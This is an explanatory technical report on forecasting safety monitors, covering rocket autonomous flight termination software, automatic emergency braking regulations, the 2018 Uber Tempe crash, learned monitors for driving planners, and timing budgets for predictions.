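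Some failures do not show up in the impact point at first. A rocket that fails to tilt after lift-off and flies straight up has an impact point close to the launch pad, well away from any town. But it is gaining energy, and a later turn could send it in any direction. The NASA system therefore also had rules about the flight itself, including rules for a missing tilt, erratic motion, a stage that fails to ignite and low performance.

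### One decision cycle

The Space Force's current flight software for ending unsafe flights is the Core Autonomous Safety Software (CASS). *Core Autonomous Safety Software (CASS) Operational Release (OR) Comparison*, by Cherry and Russett, describes its three versions, the latest of which received certification in June 2026. CASS uses only physics models, lookup tables and fixed rules, and a mission file loaded before launch contains the boundaries and rules for that flight.

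Each cycle begins with readings from the tracking sensors, typically satellite navigation receivers and inertial units (which measure acceleration and rotation). CASS can reject readings that are not valid numbers or fall outside set limits on time, position and speed. It then computes a separate impact point from each sensor's data, so that a faulty receiver does not affect the impact points from the other sensors.

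CASS can correct the predicted impact point for drag and wind, using a NASA algorithm, a model of the atmosphere, and wind data that the range can replace on the day of launch. The corrected point is more realistic than the vacuum impact point but takes more processing time, so CASS computes it only while the vehicle is above regions that the mission designers have specified, and uses the vacuum point elsewhere. Designers can also switch the correction off entirely, which seems to conflict with Simpson's warning. Presumably they then make up for the cruder forecast with wider margins in their rules.

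Next, CASS applies the mission rules to each sensor's data. Ferrell and colleagues describe four kinds of rule, which CASS also provides in some form:

- A threshold rule checks whether a quantity such as speed or acceleration has crossed a limit.
- A boundary rule checks whether the vehicle or its impact point is inside or outside a closed curve on the map.
- A gate rule checks whether the vehicle or its impact point has crossed a line.
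- A green-time rule limits how long the vehicle may fly without valid tracking data.

The green-time rule applies when the forecast has failed. If the last known impact point was 40 km from a boundary and could move towards it at 8 km per second, the vehicle could break the boundary rule after five seconds without valid data. A safe green time would have to be shorter than five seconds to allow for the delay. CASS measures the time since each sensor's last valid reading and compares it with a threshold that can depend on where the vehicle or its impact point was.

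The results then go to a vote. A rule abstains if its sensor's data are invalid, and three valid ballots make a quorum. If the vote favours termination, CASS still does not command it at once. It keeps a running signal $s$, which changes in every cycle by the length of the cycle, $\Delta$:

$$s_{k+1} = \min\{C,\ \max\{0,\ s_k \pm \Delta\}\}$$

The sign is plus when the condition for termination holds and minus when it does not, and $C$ is a cap. As $s$ grows, the command moves from "off" to "ready" and then to "activate". With a cycle of 0.1 seconds, a single spurious vote raises $s$ by 0.1, and the next cycle cancels it. If activation needed half a second of signal, it would take five consecutive votes, and the impact point in the example would move about 4 km in that time. Waiting for confirmation keeps a glitch from ending the flight of a sound rocket, but the range needs a wider margin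 $D$ to allow for the delay.

Finally, hardware outside CASS reads the state of the command and acts on it. In the NASA prototype, the command had two stages, arming and then firing, and a custom circuit took a majority vote among the flight processors before firing.

### The flight tests of 2006 and 2007

The NASA team tested parts of its prototype in a van in February 2005, using a speed limit and a boundary in place of flight rules, and then in a small aircraft. NASA's *Autonomous Flight Safety System*, a report on the project's third phase, describes the first rocket test, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 5 April 2006. (Simpson dates it 6 April.) A two-stage sounding rocket, a small research rocket that does not reach orbit, carried two satellite navigation receivers and two processors.

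The team gave one processor ordinary rules, under which a normal flight should trigger nothing. The other processor also had three rules written so that a normal flight would break them. This let the team test both possible decisions on one healthy rocket. The system was not connected to a termination system, so it could not destroy anything.

The rocket flew normally. The first processor ordered no termination, and the second ordered three, as planned. One of the two receivers lost its satellite signals from lift-off until the flight was over. A memory chip on the second processor came partly loose and stopped recording after 335 seconds, but the radio link had already sent the data to the ground.

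This is a good test of the decision logic in real flight conditions. It gives much less evidence of how the system would handle a rocket failure, because the rocket did not fail. A single flight also cannot establish a false-alarm rate. The lost receiver is perhaps the most useful result, because it shows that a sensor can fail on an otherwise normal flight, just when the system needs it.

In a second test, on SpaceX's Falcon 1 in March 2007, the team placed a fake exclusion zone on the planned path. Both processors correctly issued firing commands when the impact point entered the zone and withdrew them when the point left. But as satellites with weak signals dropped in and out of view, one receiver's navigation solution became erratic, and one processor wrongly detected first-stage burnout and second-stage ignition. A setup error had tied a moving gate, a line whose position changes during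 the flight, to the time since second-stage ignition instead of launch, so the two processors issued firing commands at different times.

The system had identified the wrong phase of the flight and so checked the rocket against a line in the wrong place. The equations for the impact point were not at fault. NASA planned to detect ignition and burnout with accelerometers in future. The latest version of CASS can also use data from the rocket's own systems for this purpose, which should help but makes the monitor less independent of the vehicle. Simpson lists that independence as a design policy, and a monitor is less useful if the same fault can affect both it and the rocket.

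### The move to autonomous systems

An autonomous termination system was first used operationally on a US military range on 19 February 2017, when SpaceX launched a Falcon 9 with cargo for the International Space Station. General Jay Raymond, then head of Air Force Space Command, said the change would save time and money by requiring fewer radars and less telemetry (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *SpaceX launch pioneered autonomous termination system*). In 2021, the Space Force credited the system with making three Falcon 9 launches possible within 11 days, because the range needed less downtime to maintain its ground instruments.

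That saving has become more important as launches have become more frequent. *Enabling Massive Gains in U.S. Launch Frequency* (Schill, 2026) reports that launches from Cape Canaveral and Vandenberg, the two main US spaceports, rose from about 10 a year in the mid-2010s to more than 100 in the mid-2020s.

The U.S. Space Force's *Flight Termination System*, a portal for launch operators, states that space launch users of these two ranges had to move to autonomous systems by 1 October 2025. Defense Daily traces the deadline to a memorandum that Raymond signed in November 2019. The deadline did not end ground-based termination. Space Systems Command's *Spaceport of The Future (SOTF) Strategic Guidance* (2023) gives the end of fiscal year 2030, five years later, as the ranges' planned date for withdrawing that service. It is unclear whether every launch operator met the 2025 deadline.

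The requirement names space launch users, so it does not obviously cover missile tests. Inside Defense reported that the Air Force was working with missile test programmes on the difficulties of adopting the new system. At the time, the Air Force still expected launch companies to finish switching to it by the end of 2023.

### The cost of an irreversible response

An unnecessary pull-up by Auto GCAS annoys the pilot, but the flight continues. A false alarm in a termination system destroys a working rocket and its payload, while a missed alarm may let a rocket fall on people. Neither mistake can be undone. A late termination can also drop wreckage on a protected area that the rocket would otherwise have flown past.

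While the impact point is far from anything that needs protection, the monitor can therefore wait and gather more data at no risk to the public, and an apparent disturbance may turn out to be a sensor fault. Once the impact point comes within the distance $D$, the monitor has to decide with the data it has. Simpson notes that a broken rule need not lead to termination, so some rules could simply contribute to a later decision.

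CASS leaves part of the choice between the two errors to the people who write the mission rules. They decide in advance what happens when too few sensors are working for a quorum:

| Valid ballots | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Two | Terminate if either says so, terminate only if both do, or a fixed answer |
| One | Follow that ballot, or a fixed answer |
| None | A fixed answer |

With two votes, ending the flight if either vote is for termination protects the public better than requiring both, but it puts the rocket at greater risk. The designers also decide whether a tied vote ends the flight. In the NASA prototype, a tie among the processors led to termination, giving priority to the public's safety.

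The prototype's firing circuit also had to guard against both errors. According to Simpson, no known single failure could fire the charges by accident, because four separate inhibits blocked firing during normal ground operations. But several single failures could stop the circuit from firing when it should, so the design used two circuits in parallel.

Ferrell and colleagues give the range's requirement as a reliability of 0.999 with 95% confidence. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 3,000 consecutive independent trials without a failure, since $0.999^{2995}$ is just under 0.05. No programme could destroy that many rockets, so most of the evidence has to come from simulations, component tests and design analysis.

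The flight software also needs scrutiny. Cherry and Russett report that the first version of CASS, certified in 2015, contained an error that could produce wrong values when a rule used the same lookup table more than once. That version had only about 13,000 lines and used explicit rules that engineers could trace. The latest version has more than 28,000 lines.

The decision to end a flight is harder when a crew is on board. NASA's *Considerations for Using Autonomous Flight Termination Software in Crewed Launch Vehicles* (2024) explains that range requirements protect the public, so NASA must add its own to protect the crew. The system may have to delay destroying the vehicle until the crew's capsule has escaped, and the impact point keeps moving during that delay. Designers must also decide whether a human should be able to override the system.

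### Fitted impact-point models

A model fitted to data could help account for drag. The vacuum calculation is fast but inaccurate, while a step-by-step simulation of the fall through the atmosphere is more accurate but slower. *A response surface model for the effects of the atmospheric drag* (Seo and Ahn) addresses the need for an accurate real-time forecast on limited computing power by using a response surface, a simple formula fitted to the results of many numerical experiments.

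Engineers do the slow work before launch. At selected times in the planned flight, they simulate the fall from a range of positions and velocities and compare each result with the vacuum calculation. They then fit formulas to three differences, in the flight time, the distance along the direction of flight and the distance to the side. During the flight, the computer calculates the vacuum impact point and adds the corrections:

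$$\hat p = p_{vac}(x) + c_k(x)$$

Here $x$ is the vehicle's current position and velocity, and $c_k$ is the correction fitted for the nearest selected time. Evaluating a short formula takes far less computation than simulating the whole fall. This kind of correction substantially reduced the prediction error in a case study of a launch vehicle's flight, but the study is not evidence from operational use. Other work on real-time impact prediction has aimed to help human safety staff. For example, *GPS based prediction of the instantaneous impact point for sounding rockets* (Montenbruck, Markgraf and colleagues, 2002) presents a satellite-navigation method developed to supplement radar.

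A response surface is arguably a learned predictor, although it is trained on a physics simulation rather than recorded flights, so it can be no more accurate than that simulation. Engineers also fit it around the planned trajectory, but the forecast matters most when the rocket has left that trajectory. A rocket tumbling far off course may be in a state that none of the simulation runs covered, and the fitted correction could then make the vacuum forecast worse. A cautious design would check whether the current state lies within the fitted range and, if not, use the uncorrected vacuum point with a wider margin.

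There is no public record of a range using a response surface or a neural network to predict impact points in service. Ranges also seem to have only a modest incentive to adopt one. The fall of a known vehicle follows well-understood equations, and CASS already has a physics-based correction for drag and wind. A fitted model would mainly save computing time, and the people certifying it would need evidence that it works on failing rockets, but real data on such failures are scarce.

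## How do cars use forecasts to brake in time?

Braking for no reason does much less harm than destroying a working rocket, but it could happen far more often because cars pass close to other vehicles and people all day. An emergency braking system that was only slightly too cautious would interrupt every trip.

The simplest forecast for such a system is the time to collision, which is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. India's standard for these systems, AISC's *Approval of vehicles with regard to the Advanced Emergency Braking System (AEBS)* (2026), defines it in this way:

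$$\mathrm{TTC} = \frac{d}{v_{own} - v_{lead}}$$

Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second comes up behind a lorry travelling at 15, with a gap of 40 metres. The closing speed is 10 metres per second, so the time to collision is 4 seconds. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 2 seconds to slow to the lorry's speed, and the gap shrinks by 10 metres in that time. The system must therefore start braking before the gap falls below 10 metres, when the time to collision is 1 second. To warn the driver 0.8 seconds before that, it must sound the alarm when the gap is 18 metres.

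The latest time to collision at which braking can still prevent the crash is the closing speed divided by twice the deceleration. If the lorry were stationary, the closing speed would be 25 metres per second and the car would have to start braking 2.5 seconds before the projected crash. A car that used a fixed threshold would therefore brake too late at high closing speeds or too early at low ones.

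The learned part of a production system is usually the camera software that recognises vehicles and pedestrians, and none of this arithmetic is learned.

### What the rules require

The US rule is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) adopted in May 2024. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a new car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in its lane at speeds up to 62 mph. It must also brake automatically at speeds up to 90 mph when it is about to hit a vehicle, and up to 45 mph when it detects a pedestrian, in darkness as well as daylight.

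Most manufacturers have until 1 September 2029 to comply with the rule, and on 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving that deadline to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that almost all light vehicles already have some form of automatic braking, but that 2025 models struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. Despite the announcement's title, the extension is only a proposal, so the 2029 date still stands. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes a safety group that calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The carmakers' trade association said the rule would "endlessly" frustrate drivers, and sued over it in January 2025. The case has been on hold since that February.

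The carmakers' complaint has some basis in physics. Moving 2 metres sideways at a lateral acceleration of 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. A car that can brake at 9 metres per second squared and is closing on a stationary vehicle at 10 metres per second can wait until 0.6 seconds before impact, when it is too late to swerve. At 25 metres per second, it must start braking 1.4 seconds before impact, when an alert driver still has time to steer around the obstacle and may be about to do so. A system that avoids every high-speed collision will therefore sometimes brake for drivers who would have avoided the obstacle themselves.

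UN Regulation 152, which came into force in January 2020, specifies how hard the car must brake. *UN R152*, an entry on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, describes a 2026 proposal to clarify that emergency braking means demanding a deceleration of at least 5.0 metres per second squared. The warning would have to come at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, or when braking starts if the danger appears too suddenly. The original regulation covers rear-end collisions with cars and impacts with pedestrians. A draft by the European Commission would update EU law to refer to a later version that also covers cyclists.

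Braking systems that pass the official tests may perform worse on the road. According to a UN meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, Canada's representative reported that in tests beyond the official ones, systems performed worse with some colours of pedestrian clothing and best with blue trousers and a black shirt. Standard test dummies wear the same colours, so manufacturers may have tuned their systems to the dummy.

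### Forecasting other road users

A car's software has data on what the car is about to do, but not on what the driver ahead will do. Time to collision is calculated by assuming that both vehicles keep their present speeds.

This assumption can fail within a second. Suppose two cars travel at 25 metres per second, 30 metres apart. The closing speed is zero, so the formula predicts no collision. The front car then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. One second later, the formula gives a time to collision of 3.25 seconds, but if the front car keeps braking and the rear car does nothing, they will collide in 1.7 seconds.

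Pedestrians are harder still, because the formula only applies to something already in the car's path. For a person walking towards the road, the system must first forecast whether their path will cross the car's. The person may stop at the kerb, speed up, or react to the car, so the right forecast can depend on what the car does next.

Learned trajectory forecasters deal with this uncertainty by producing several possible futures. The input is typically the recent positions of everyone nearby and a map of the road. For each road user, the output is a set of candidate paths with probabilities:

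$$\{(p_m,\ \hat y^{\,m}_1, \dots, \hat y^{\,m}_H)\}_{m=1}^{M}$$

Here $\hat y^{\,m}_k$ is the predicted position at step $k$ on path $m$, $p_m$ is the probability of that path, and the $H$ steps usually cover a few seconds. Some models also give a margin of uncertainty around each position.

A monitor has to check each predicted path separately. If a pedestrian has a 70% chance of waiting at the kerb and a 30% chance of crossing, the average of the two paths ends partway into the road, where the pedestrian would be unlikely to stop. The designers must also decide how probable a collision has to be before the car brakes. With a threshold of 40%, the car would not brake for this pedestrian. With a threshold of 20% it would, but it would also brake for many people who would have waited.

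### The Uber crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the vehicle's data to reconstruct what the software did in those seconds.

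The software predicted an object's path from its tracking history (where it had been) and a goal that depended on its type. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally had the goal of continuing along that lane. An object of unknown type had no goal, and the software assumed it would stay still. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's tracking history and started again.

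| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
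| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it had no way to assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk, so it could have predicted her crossing only by tracking her consistently.

Her motion seems to have been easy to predict. She had just entered the left lane 3.9 seconds before impact and was partly in the car's lane 2.4 seconds later. The left lane is 13.6 feet wide, so she was moving at roughly 5.7 feet per second, a brisk walk. A forecast that kept her past positions and extended them in a straight line could have shown the danger almost 4 seconds before impact, and the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop at full braking.

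The NTSB does not specify which parts of the software were learned. The classifier probably was, but the goals and the resetting of the history look like rules written by engineers. If so, the crash is weak evidence against learned forecasting itself. The classifier's uncertainty about an unusual object was foreseeable, but the rules discarded data about her movement each time the label changed.

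The software recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. Uber had programmed it to suppress braking for one second in such situations so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The company was worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. No alert sounded when the second began, and the operator was looking down at a phone until about a second before impact.

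When the suppression ended, the car was less than 4 metres from the pedestrian. The software still did not brake hard, because Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and allowed hard braking only if it would prevent the collision entirely. The software sounded an alert and began planning a gradual slowdown, but the car hit her at 39 mph.

The faulty path prediction had already wasted far more time than the one-second delay, which used up most of what was left. Removing the delay alone would not have been enough, because Uber also let deceleration increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum, and braking from the moment the software recognised the emergency would have reduced the speed by only about 8 mph.

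Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off during automated driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, the impact speed would have been below 10 mph.

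In the 17 cases, slowing the car gave the pedestrian time to move out of its way. Uber's rule against braking merely to soften a collision was therefore a mistake even if the only goal was to avoid collisions, because slowing down can prevent a collision that seems unavoidable.

After the crash, Uber kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, added crossing mid-block as a possible goal, removed the suppression and left Volvo's braking switched on. In Uber's own simulation, the September 2018 version of the software predicted the crossing and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact. The simulation used the crash that had prompted the changes, so it shows that they fixed this failure but not how they would handle a different one. Leaving Volvo's system on protects against a wider range of failures. Synergistic Simplex, a more recent research design, builds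 such a second, simpler layer into the architecture.

### Predicting failures from inside a planner

Some newer driving systems replace the separate steps of classification and path prediction with one neural network that plans the car's path directly from camera images, so a monitor has no list of labels to check. One proposal is to monitor the network's internal representation, the numbers it computes between image and plan, in the hope of detecting when the network is performing poorly.

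Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tested this idea on two networks using recorded drives. VAD plans a path as six points over the next three seconds, and LaneSegNet maps the lanes. They trained small neural networks to predict failures from each network's internal representations, and trained others on information available outside the network. For VAD, this information was the planned path, the driving command (such as "turn left") and the car's own state. For LaneSegNet, it was only the lanes the network had drawn.

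The scores below are the chance that the monitor rates a randomly chosen failure as riskier than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Failure to predict | Internal representation | Outside information | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneSegNet: lanes misplaced by more than 0.5 m on average | 0.780 | 0.825 | 0.811 |
| VAD: path more than 2 m from the human driver's on average | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
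| VAD: path touches the road boundary when the human driver's did not | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| VAD: path comes within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | Not reported |

The outside information did as well as the internal representation or better in every row, and combining the two brought no clear improvement over the outside information alone. This is useful for anyone building a monitor, because the outside information for VAD is 24 numbers, compared with 512 for the internal planning representation, and does not require access to the network's internals.

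On a combined measure of large deviations and collisions, a monitor using the network's internal representation did better than one using the planned path and command, or one using the car's state and command. It did worse only than a monitor using the path, state and command together. A study that compared it with just one of the weaker baselines would have concluded that using the internal representation helped.

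The last row matters most for safety, and neither monitor does well there. The outside monitor had no information about where other road users were, so it could only learn that some speeds and paths are riskier than others. The other VAD scores also need careful interpretation, because a path 2 metres from the human driver's may be safe. The team used recordings, so the car never followed its planned path and nobody could react to it. The team also used simple monitors and only two networks, so a more elaborate monitor might still extract useful information from inside a network.

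### Comparing a planner's reasoning with its path

Other driving models produce a written explanation along with a path. Alpamayo 1.5, an open model from NVIDIA, might output a path for the next 6.4 seconds and an explanation that the car will change lanes because the one ahead is slow. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested whether a monitor could detect dangerous plans by checking whether the path matches the explanation.

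The team collected 150 pairs of explanations and paths in a simulator that reconstructs scenes from real drives. A third of the explanations were unreliable, mostly because they described something that was not there, such as a car ahead that was in fact in the next lane. The team removed these pairs by hand and tested the monitors on the remaining 100. Human annotators judged 26 of those paths inconsistent with their explanations and 9 unsafe, including 7 that were both.

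In the best monitors, a second AI model received the explanation, the path and the path's position relative to the lane, and scored how well the explanation matched the path. Without the lane data, a car following a bend looks as if it is changing lanes. For comparison, the team built a time-headway monitor, which does not use the explanation and raises an alarm if any road user is in the area the car could reach within 2 seconds.

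The model was to produce a new plan every 100 milliseconds, so a monitor that checks every plan has that long to respond.

| Monitor | Unsafe paths flagged (of 9) | False alarms (of 91 safe paths) | Median latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time headway | 4 | 33 | Not timed |
| Fixed rules matching phrases to movements | 2 | 20 | 2.1 ms |
| Lane-aware, Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 18 | Not timed |
| Lane-aware, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 7 | 21 | 3,750 ms |
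| Lane-aware, Qwen3.5-4B | 7 | 32 | 30,500 ms |
| Lane-aware, Jev 1.14 | 7 | 38 | 102 ms |

At 20 metres per second, a car travels 75 metres while DeepSeek checks one plan. Qwen finishes its check well after the 6.4-second plan has ended. Jev is much faster because it returns a probability for each possible score instead of generating text, but it raises more false alarms than the time-headway monitor. Its median check time is also slightly over the limit, and one check in twenty takes longer than 156 milliseconds. These times include the network delay to a remote server, which an on-board computer would avoid, but not the time needed to prepare the lane data.

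The lane-aware monitors found more of the unsafe paths in the main test than the time-headway monitor did. On 15 unsafe paths from deliberately hazardous scenes, they flagged 7 to 10, while the time-headway monitor flagged 4. But Yu and colleagues chose time headway as a simple reference point, and it is much weaker than a good conventional safety monitor. The detection rates are also very uncertain, because the main test had only 9 unsafe paths.

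Most of the false alarms would remain even with a better AI judge. Nineteen of the 91 safe paths were inconsistent with their explanations, so even a perfect inconsistency detector would flag them. The test also excluded 50 pairs of paths and explanations because the explanations were unreliable. This is a more serious problem, because a car in traffic would have no human annotator to remove such explanations, and the excluded pairs contained 8 of the 17 unsafe paths in the whole collection.

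One way to reduce false alarms is to raise an alarm only after two inconsistent plans in a row, much as the rocket software waits for repeated votes. With Qwen as the judge, this raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88%, but lowered the share of inconsistent plans caught from 88% to 60%. All of these tests ran on saved plans, and no alarm changed how the simulated car drove.

### When braking is not safe

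Braking on a false alarm is more dangerous when another car is following closely. Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second brakes to a stop at 8 metres per second squared, and the driver behind, travelling at the same speed, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard. The gap between them shrinks by 37.5 metres. Many drivers follow about one second behind, or 25 metres at this speed, so they would hit the car in front.

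If the front car brakes at 5 metres per second squared instead, and the driver behind still brakes at 8, the gap shrinks by only 15 metres and the cars do not collide. But gentler braking has to start earlier, so it needs a longer forecast. Braking hard is usually still better when the danger ahead is certain, because a rear-end collision between two cars tends to be less harmful than hitting a pedestrian, but in a false alarm the only real risk comes from the braking.

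Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode before the fatal one, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB gives no cause for these collisions, so they may be unrelated to needless braking. After Uber removed the one-second suppression, it reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph. NHTSA is now asking for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking as part of its review of the US rule.

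Stopping can also leave a car in a dangerous place. A car stopped short of a wall meets the end condition of the backup-trajectory test, but one stopped in a motorway lane, just beyond a blind bend or on a railway crossing does not, because something else may hit it. On ice, hard braking may also slow the car less than the forecast assumed. In these situations, it may be safer to slow down gradually, keep moving to a better place or steer around the hazard. Each of these requires a forecast of traffic behind or beside the car as well as ahead of it.

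Designers can require more certainty for more disruptive responses. When Yu and colleagues set their lane-aware monitors to flag only the clearest contradictions, 77% to 88% of the alarms were correct, depending on the judge, but the monitors caught only 27% to 42% of the inconsistent plans. The researchers suggest this setting for disruptive responses such as a fallback manoeuvre. The most sensitive setting caught at least 88% of the inconsistent plans, but it raised so many false alarms that they recommend it only for minor responses such as saving a plan for engineers to review.

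## How fast must a prediction be?

A monitor must predict a collision while there is still time for braking to prevent it. How long the prediction may take therefore depends on how fast the machine is moving and how much time the safe response needs. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, points out that the world keeps changing while a robot senses and computes, so a suitable target can be out of date before the robot acts on it. Extrapolating old measurements to the present partly corrects for this, but the distance travelled during the delay is no longer available for braking.

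### The time budget

The budget starts when the sensors could first register the danger, and ends when the machine would break a safety limit if nothing intervened. Every step of the response has to fit into that time:

$$t_{available} \ge \tau_{sense} + \tau_{infer} + \tau_{decide} + \tau_{act} + t_{rec}$$

The first two terms are the sensor delay and the time the predictor takes. $\tau_{decide}$ is the time spent deciding whether to respond, including any wait for confirmation, and $\tau_{act}$ is the delay before the brakes or control surfaces take effect. To prevent the violation, the response must take effect at least $t_{rec}$ before it. The lead time starts at the warning and must cover everything that follows.

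Suppose a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) approaches a stationary obstacle and can brake at 7 metres per second squared. With a total delay of $\tau$ seconds before it brakes, it needs

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 30\,\tau + 64.3 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. Each 100 milliseconds of delay adds 3 metres. A car that starts braking 3 metres too late hits the obstacle at 6.5 metres per second (23 km/h), because that is the speed it would have shed over the last 3 metres of a full stop.

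The car takes 4.3 seconds and 64 metres to brake to a stop, but $t_{rec}$ is only 2.1 seconds, the time it would take to cover that distance without braking. A monitor that extrapolates the car's present speed needs a prediction horizon of 2.1 seconds plus the delays. One that simulates the braking, as the backup-trajectory test does, needs a horizon of more than 4.3 seconds because it must predict the car's motion until it stops.

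The delays below are illustrative, but they show how a budget might add up.

| Stage | Delay | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next sensor reading, at 10 readings a second | Up to 100 ms | 3.0 m |
| Processing the reading | 50 ms | 1.5 m |
| Computing the forecast | 20 ms | 0.6 m |
| Waiting for a second reading to confirm the danger | 100 ms | 3.0 m |
| Brakes building up to full force over 300 ms | Equivalent to 150 ms | 4.5 m |
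| Braking at 7 m/s² | | 64.3 m |
| Total | 420 ms before full braking | 76.9 m |

The forecast is the smallest of these delays. Computing it twice as fast would save 30 centimetres of travel, while doubling the sensor rate would save 3 metres. If the forecast took 200 milliseconds instead of 20, it would become the largest delay.

Delay adds proportionally more to a car's stopping distance at low speed. At 10 metres per second the same car needs only 7 metres to brake, and the 420 milliseconds of delay add another 4. In faster machines, the same delay has a much larger absolute effect. The F-16 that Auto GCAS rescued in May 2016 lost about 90 feet of height every 100 milliseconds, and a delay of that length would move the impact point of the rocket in the earlier example by almost 800 metres.

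### Average latency, worst case and update rate

Researchers usually report a monitor's average latency, but a safety argument needs the worst-case execution time (the longest the computation can take on the given hardware) and the update rate (how often the monitor produces a new forecast).

A monitor can update its forecasts often and still have high latency. A chain of processors working on successive camera images might deliver 30 forecasts a second, each based on an image already 200 milliseconds old. Fast computation also helps little if the monitor seldom runs it. If readings arrive every $P$ seconds and the monitor needs at most $C$ seconds to process one, a danger that appears just after a reading may go unreported for $P + C$ seconds. With readings 100 milliseconds apart, cutting $C$ from 10 milliseconds to 5 reduces this delay from 110 milliseconds to 105.

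Averages can also hide rare slow predictions. Suppose a predictor takes 10 milliseconds in 999 cases out of 1,000 and 500 milliseconds in the remaining one. Its average is only 10.5 milliseconds, but at ten predictions a second, a slow one occurs about every 100 seconds. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 15 metres before that prediction arrives.

Slow answers may also be more likely at dangerous moments. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), a report on a US Air Force Research Laboratory project, describes processor tests of software for a spacecraft inspection task. The primary controller was a neural network. A runtime assurance filter, which was not learned, solved an optimisation problem to keep the network's commands safe. The filter took longer when it had to intervene than when the commands were already safe. A benchmark run only during uneventful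 operation would therefore underestimate the time such a filter needs.

The longest times observed in these tests were well below 2 milliseconds for the neural controllers and most versions of the filter, and the project judged them fast enough for control at up to 10 cycles a second. *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024) reports how much the times varied on a radiation-tolerant processor, with 10,000 test cases for each configuration. The neural controller averaged about 0.026 milliseconds, but its slowest case took 0.156, six times as long. One version of the filter averaged 0.124 milliseconds and took at most 0.404.

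The slowest neural run took 0.79 milliseconds, about 30 times the average, because it included just-in-time compilation, which translates a program into machine code when it first runs. Engineers can avoid this delay by running the program once beforehand, but it could recur if the software restarted in flight.

Finding a predictor's worst-case running time requires an analysis of the program and the hardware it runs on, because a test can miss rare slow runs. If none of 10,000 independent runs exceeds a time limit, one can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 3 runs in 10,000 would exceed it. At ten predictions a second, that rate would allow a late prediction every five or six minutes.

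Many neural networks perform the same number of operations for every input, which makes their running time easier to predict. Models that generate written answers, such as the slower of Yu and colleagues' driving monitors, are an exception. Variation in running time comes largely from the surrounding software and the chip, which are built for average speed. Nesti and colleagues note that this variation increases when several networks share a graphics processor (GPU) and compete for the same memory and data connections. A self-driving car typically runs several networks at once.

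### When a deadline passes

The simplest policy is to treat a missing forecast as a warning and start the backup manoeuvre. If the monitor uses the backup-trajectory test and the model is accurate, this is safe because the current state passed the test one step earlier. A late forecast then causes a needless intervention rather than a crash. The design still needs a separate timer that always fires on time.

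Needless interventions could be frequent, though. A monitor that makes ten forecasts a second makes 36,000 an hour. If one in 100,000 were late, a car with this policy would brake unnecessarily about once every three hours of driving.

The monitor could instead keep using the previous forecast for as long as it covers the time budget. If a forecast rules out a collision for 4 seconds and the car needs about 2.6 seconds to detect and prevent one, the forecast stays usable for roughly 1.4 seconds. The green-time rule for rockets works the same way. However, an old forecast doesn't account for a pedestrian who has stepped into the road since the last reading. A cautious designer would allow much less than 1.4 seconds and use a simpler forecast, such as time to collision, in the meantime.

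### What learned monitors cost

Some of the most detailed timing figures for learned monitors come from robot arms. A neural network called a policy turns camera images into a short sequence of movements. The arm carries out some of them, and then the policy plans again. The monitor predicts whether the robot will fail at its task, for example by dropping a book it should put on a shelf.

*Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) feeds recent images and the planned movements into a large network that predicts a compressed description of the upcoming scene. A much smaller network turns these predictions into a failure score. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) combines a detector, which evaluates the current image, with a predictor, which evaluates where the planned movements will lead.

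| Monitor | Hardware | Mean time | Distance a car covers at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP, detector | A800 GPU | 9.7 ms | 0.3 m |
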